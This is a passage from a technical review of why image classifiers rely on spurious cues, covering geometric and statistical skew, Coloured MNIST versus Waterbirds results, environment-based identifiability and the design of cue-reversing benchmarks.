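- The cue and the core feature occupy separate inputs.

In the simplest such task, the core feature and the cue are each +1 or −1, and each class has at least one example whose cue points to the other class. The linear classifier with the widest margin between the classes then ignores the cue, however strong it is. This does not hold for handwritten digits. Nagarajan and colleagues split the digits into 0–4 and 5–9, passed the images through a fixed random layer so that a linear classifier could separate the classes, and appended the cue as one more input. As they raised the cue strength from 0.5 to 1, the widest-margin classifier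 did progressively worse on a test in which every cue was reversed.

"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" attributes reliance on the cue to the larger weights a classifier needs to separate more images. The paper reports this pattern on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 but does not prove why it happens, suggesting that larger sets may contain more rare and difficult images. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the many images where it matches the label and learning only enough about digits to handle the few where it doesn't. The paper calls this a geometric skew.

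Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the cue is ±1 and every training image must have a margin of at least 1, the weight on the cue lies roughly between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

A stronger cue leaves fewer counterexamples, which makes r smaller. If r is 0.04, the cue gets a weight of at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers an image's margin by at least 1.2, enough for the model to misclassify an image that had a margin of 1. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and reversing the cue has little effect.

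Gradient descent adds a second problem, the statistical skew. In the first training steps, the weight on the cue grows in proportion to 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the cue strength. As the loss falls, the updates shrink, so this early reliance on the cue fades very slowly. The cue's influence relative to the core feature shrinks only with the logarithm of the training time, so halving the influence that remains after 1,000 units of time takes about a million units. The upper limit on this influence is proportional to ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is 1.7 at a cue strength of 0.85 and 6.9 at 0.999.

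Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical skew by comparing networks trained on two datasets. The first contained two copies of every image, one with the matching cue and one with the opposite cue, so the cue did not predict the label. The second repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating images doesn't change which ones a classifier has to separate, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the second set were still more vulnerable when the cue changed at test time. This held for a fully connected network on digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line. Balancing a dataset by repeating its counterexamples should therefore remove the statistical skew but not the geometric one, because the copies add no new handwriting.

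Neither skew depends on the images being digits, so photographs with equally scarce counterexamples should give results more like those on digits. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) supports this. It added artificial cues to clinical datasets and compared ERM with methods designed to cope with unseen environments. These methods beat ERM significantly only when the cue was extremely strong. ERM then relied on the cue completely and did worse than guessing on the reversed test, so the other methods had a lot of room to improve on it. Even so, they did far worse than a model trained on data without the added cue.

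Of the proposed explanations, cue strength has the widest experimental support. Models relied more on the cue when it was stronger, both in digit tasks and in the Waterbirds images of Hermann and colleagues. On clinical data, whether the special methods had any advantage depended on cue strength. But cue strength does not explain why several methods that did well on digits failed on Waterbirds, where the cue is also strong.

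### What differs between the environments

The environments of Coloured MNIST differ only in how strongly colour predicts the label, whereas nearly everything about the images changes between the domains of a collection such as PACS.

Zhou and colleagues analysed when a learner can find the core feature by comparing environments. In their model, the input has a core part and a cue part. The label depends on the core part in the same way in every environment, while the cue part's relation to the core part differs between at least two of them. Most of their results assume linear relations and normally distributed inputs.

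According to one of these results, the comparison singles out the core part if the environments differ in every direction in which the cue part can vary. This takes at least one more environment than there are such directions. A single colour needs two environments, and a background with 100 independent properties would need 101, unless its variation has some simpler structure.

The amount of data matters as well. In their model, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

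k(d − k) / (E · γ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number that belong to the core part, E the number of environments and γ the size of the cue's shift between them. For digits, Zhou and colleagues use the difference in colour error between the environments as a stand-in for γ. If the formula carried over to networks, the original Coloured MNIST, with a difference of 0.1, would need 16 times as many images as a version with a difference of 0.4.

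Enough data may still not be sufficient. Zhou and colleagues construct tasks in which an exhaustive search over candidate features finds the core feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can. The result depends on an unproven assumption that a certain problem of finding sparse patterns is hard, and it concerns worst cases. It already holds with two environments. They then list four kinds of structure, any one of which makes fast recovery possible:

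- The core part consists of only a few features.
- A matrix that compares the environments clearly separates the core directions from the cue directions.
- The cue's correlation with the label changes detectably between environments, while that of the core feature stays the same.
- Core feature and cue are uncorrelated within each environment.

Coloured MNIST has been classed as tractable, along with CelebA and Waterbirds, because its cue has few dimensions and shifts strongly, so simple correlations expose it. In the original construction, colour correlates with the label at 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, while the digit class correlates at 0.5 in both. With 25,000 images per environment, chance typically moves these numbers by less than 0.01, so the four correlations are enough to identify the cue. This check assumes that each image has already been reduced to a colour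 and a digit class, which a network has to do for itself.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that collections like those in DomainBed are harder because their shifts are subtle and involve many dimensions, but they ran no experiments on those collections. Their results on photographs fit the description of CelebA and Waterbirds as tractable. With a strong cue, IRM beat ERM by six points in worst-group accuracy on both, although it did slightly worse than ERM on the CelebA task of OoD-Bench. When they removed the bias, IRM's lead shrank to one or two points, but removing it weakened the cue as well as changing the environments, as in their digit experiments.

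A more direct test would leave the colours unchanged and vary the mix of digits between environments, or add cues that vary in many directions at once. Zhou and colleagues did neither. Nagarajan and colleagues assumed a fixed distribution of the core feature, noting that ERM fails more easily when that distribution varies. Until someone runs such a test, the idea that simple environments explain the gap remains a plausible conjecture.

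### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

A network pretrained on ImageNet can recognise many objects before it sees the misleading cue, which could make the core feature easier to use on photographs. The Waterbirds and domino results of Kirichenko and colleagues fit this explanation, but the two experiments differed in both images and starting weights, so they do not isolate the effect of pretraining.

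Hermann and colleagues tested two kinds of network on Waterbirds with the same six background changes. One was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights for 30 epochs. The other was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, in which they trained only a new last layer, for 15 epochs. Both were sensitive to how available the background was. The researchers conclude that pretraining helps and can change how available a feature is, perhaps through invariances the network learned earlier.

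However, the networks also differed in depth, in how many of their weights could change and in length of training. Depth is an unlikely reason for the benefit, since deeper networks relied more on the shortcut in the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues. Freezing the features is a more serious confound because a frozen network cannot learn new background features, so the benefit might come from the freezing itself. The obvious experiment is to train one architecture on the same images in the same way, once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights.

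Experiments with networks trained from scratch suggest that pretraining is at most part of the reason photographs and digits give different results. Scimeca and colleagues started from random weights with both faces and simple shapes, and their networks still showed milder preferences on faces. Results also vary between photographic tasks, as the ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Waterbirds relied heavily on the background.

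### The case for testing on digits

If a method cannot ignore a cue that researchers know about and can set to any strength, there is little reason to trust it with cues that nobody has identified. Nagarajan and colleagues make this argument for tasks that meet their five conditions, and say that any method claimed to handle unfamiliar data should at least solve such tasks. Each condition excludes one cause of failure, so it is easier to see why a method failed.

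A method that scores badly on digits may still work on photographs. Last-layer retraining, for example, did poorly on the noisy digits but well on Waterbirds. A failure on digits counts most against a method when someone can trace it to the method's objective, as Kamath and colleagues did for IRMv1, and less when the cause may be a detail of the task, such as its flipped labels.

Photographic benchmarks often cannot provide the same test because their test images do not reverse any cue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) both point out that in collections such as Office and VLCS, the features specific to one source do not correlate with the classes. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with adjustable cues, compares existing datasets on this point. The table summarises part of that comparison.

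| Dataset | Cue tied to the label in training | Test environment absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | yes | yes |
| The other DomainBed datasets | not by design | yes |
| Waterbirds, CelebA hair colour | yes | no |
| WILDS-FMoW (satellite images) | label frequencies differ between African and other regions | yes, images from later years |

The test images of WILDS-FMoW are several years newer than the training images, but the link between region and label does not reverse between the two sets. A method that removes reliance on region may therefore not improve test results, even if it works as intended.

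A result from digits can also reappear on richer images when researchers reproduce the conditions. On many benchmarks, networks that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on data from a new source, so choosing the best network on familiar data works well. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that this pattern breaks down on a version of Coloured MNIST with wrong training labels, where higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on new data. The same happened on satellite images in which the source of an image was correlated with its label. In both cases, the networks had fitted the wrong labels. On the satellite images, the pattern returned when the researchers used clean labels or stopped training early. Changing only the label noise on one set of photographs gives better evidence than comparing different datasets.

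Digit tasks also make it easy to build a baseline that cannot use the core feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends testing such baselines, because shortcut learning is most deceptive when it goes unnoticed and the most popular benchmarks still draw their test data from the training distribution. The colour-only network in ReBias is such a baseline for coloured digits, but its counterpart for photographs, BagNet18, can still recognise small parts of objects.

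A method's success on digit tasks is much weaker evidence than its failure. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a few were greenish, with no link between the tint and the animal. When they tinted every test image green, a ResNet lost at least 20 points of accuracy. They traced the loss to a correlation, invisible in the pictures, between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. The usual digit tasks don't test for this kind of failure, because their designers deliberately add a cue that is linked to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues expect many more such mechanisms in real data and leave open whether one method could handle them all.
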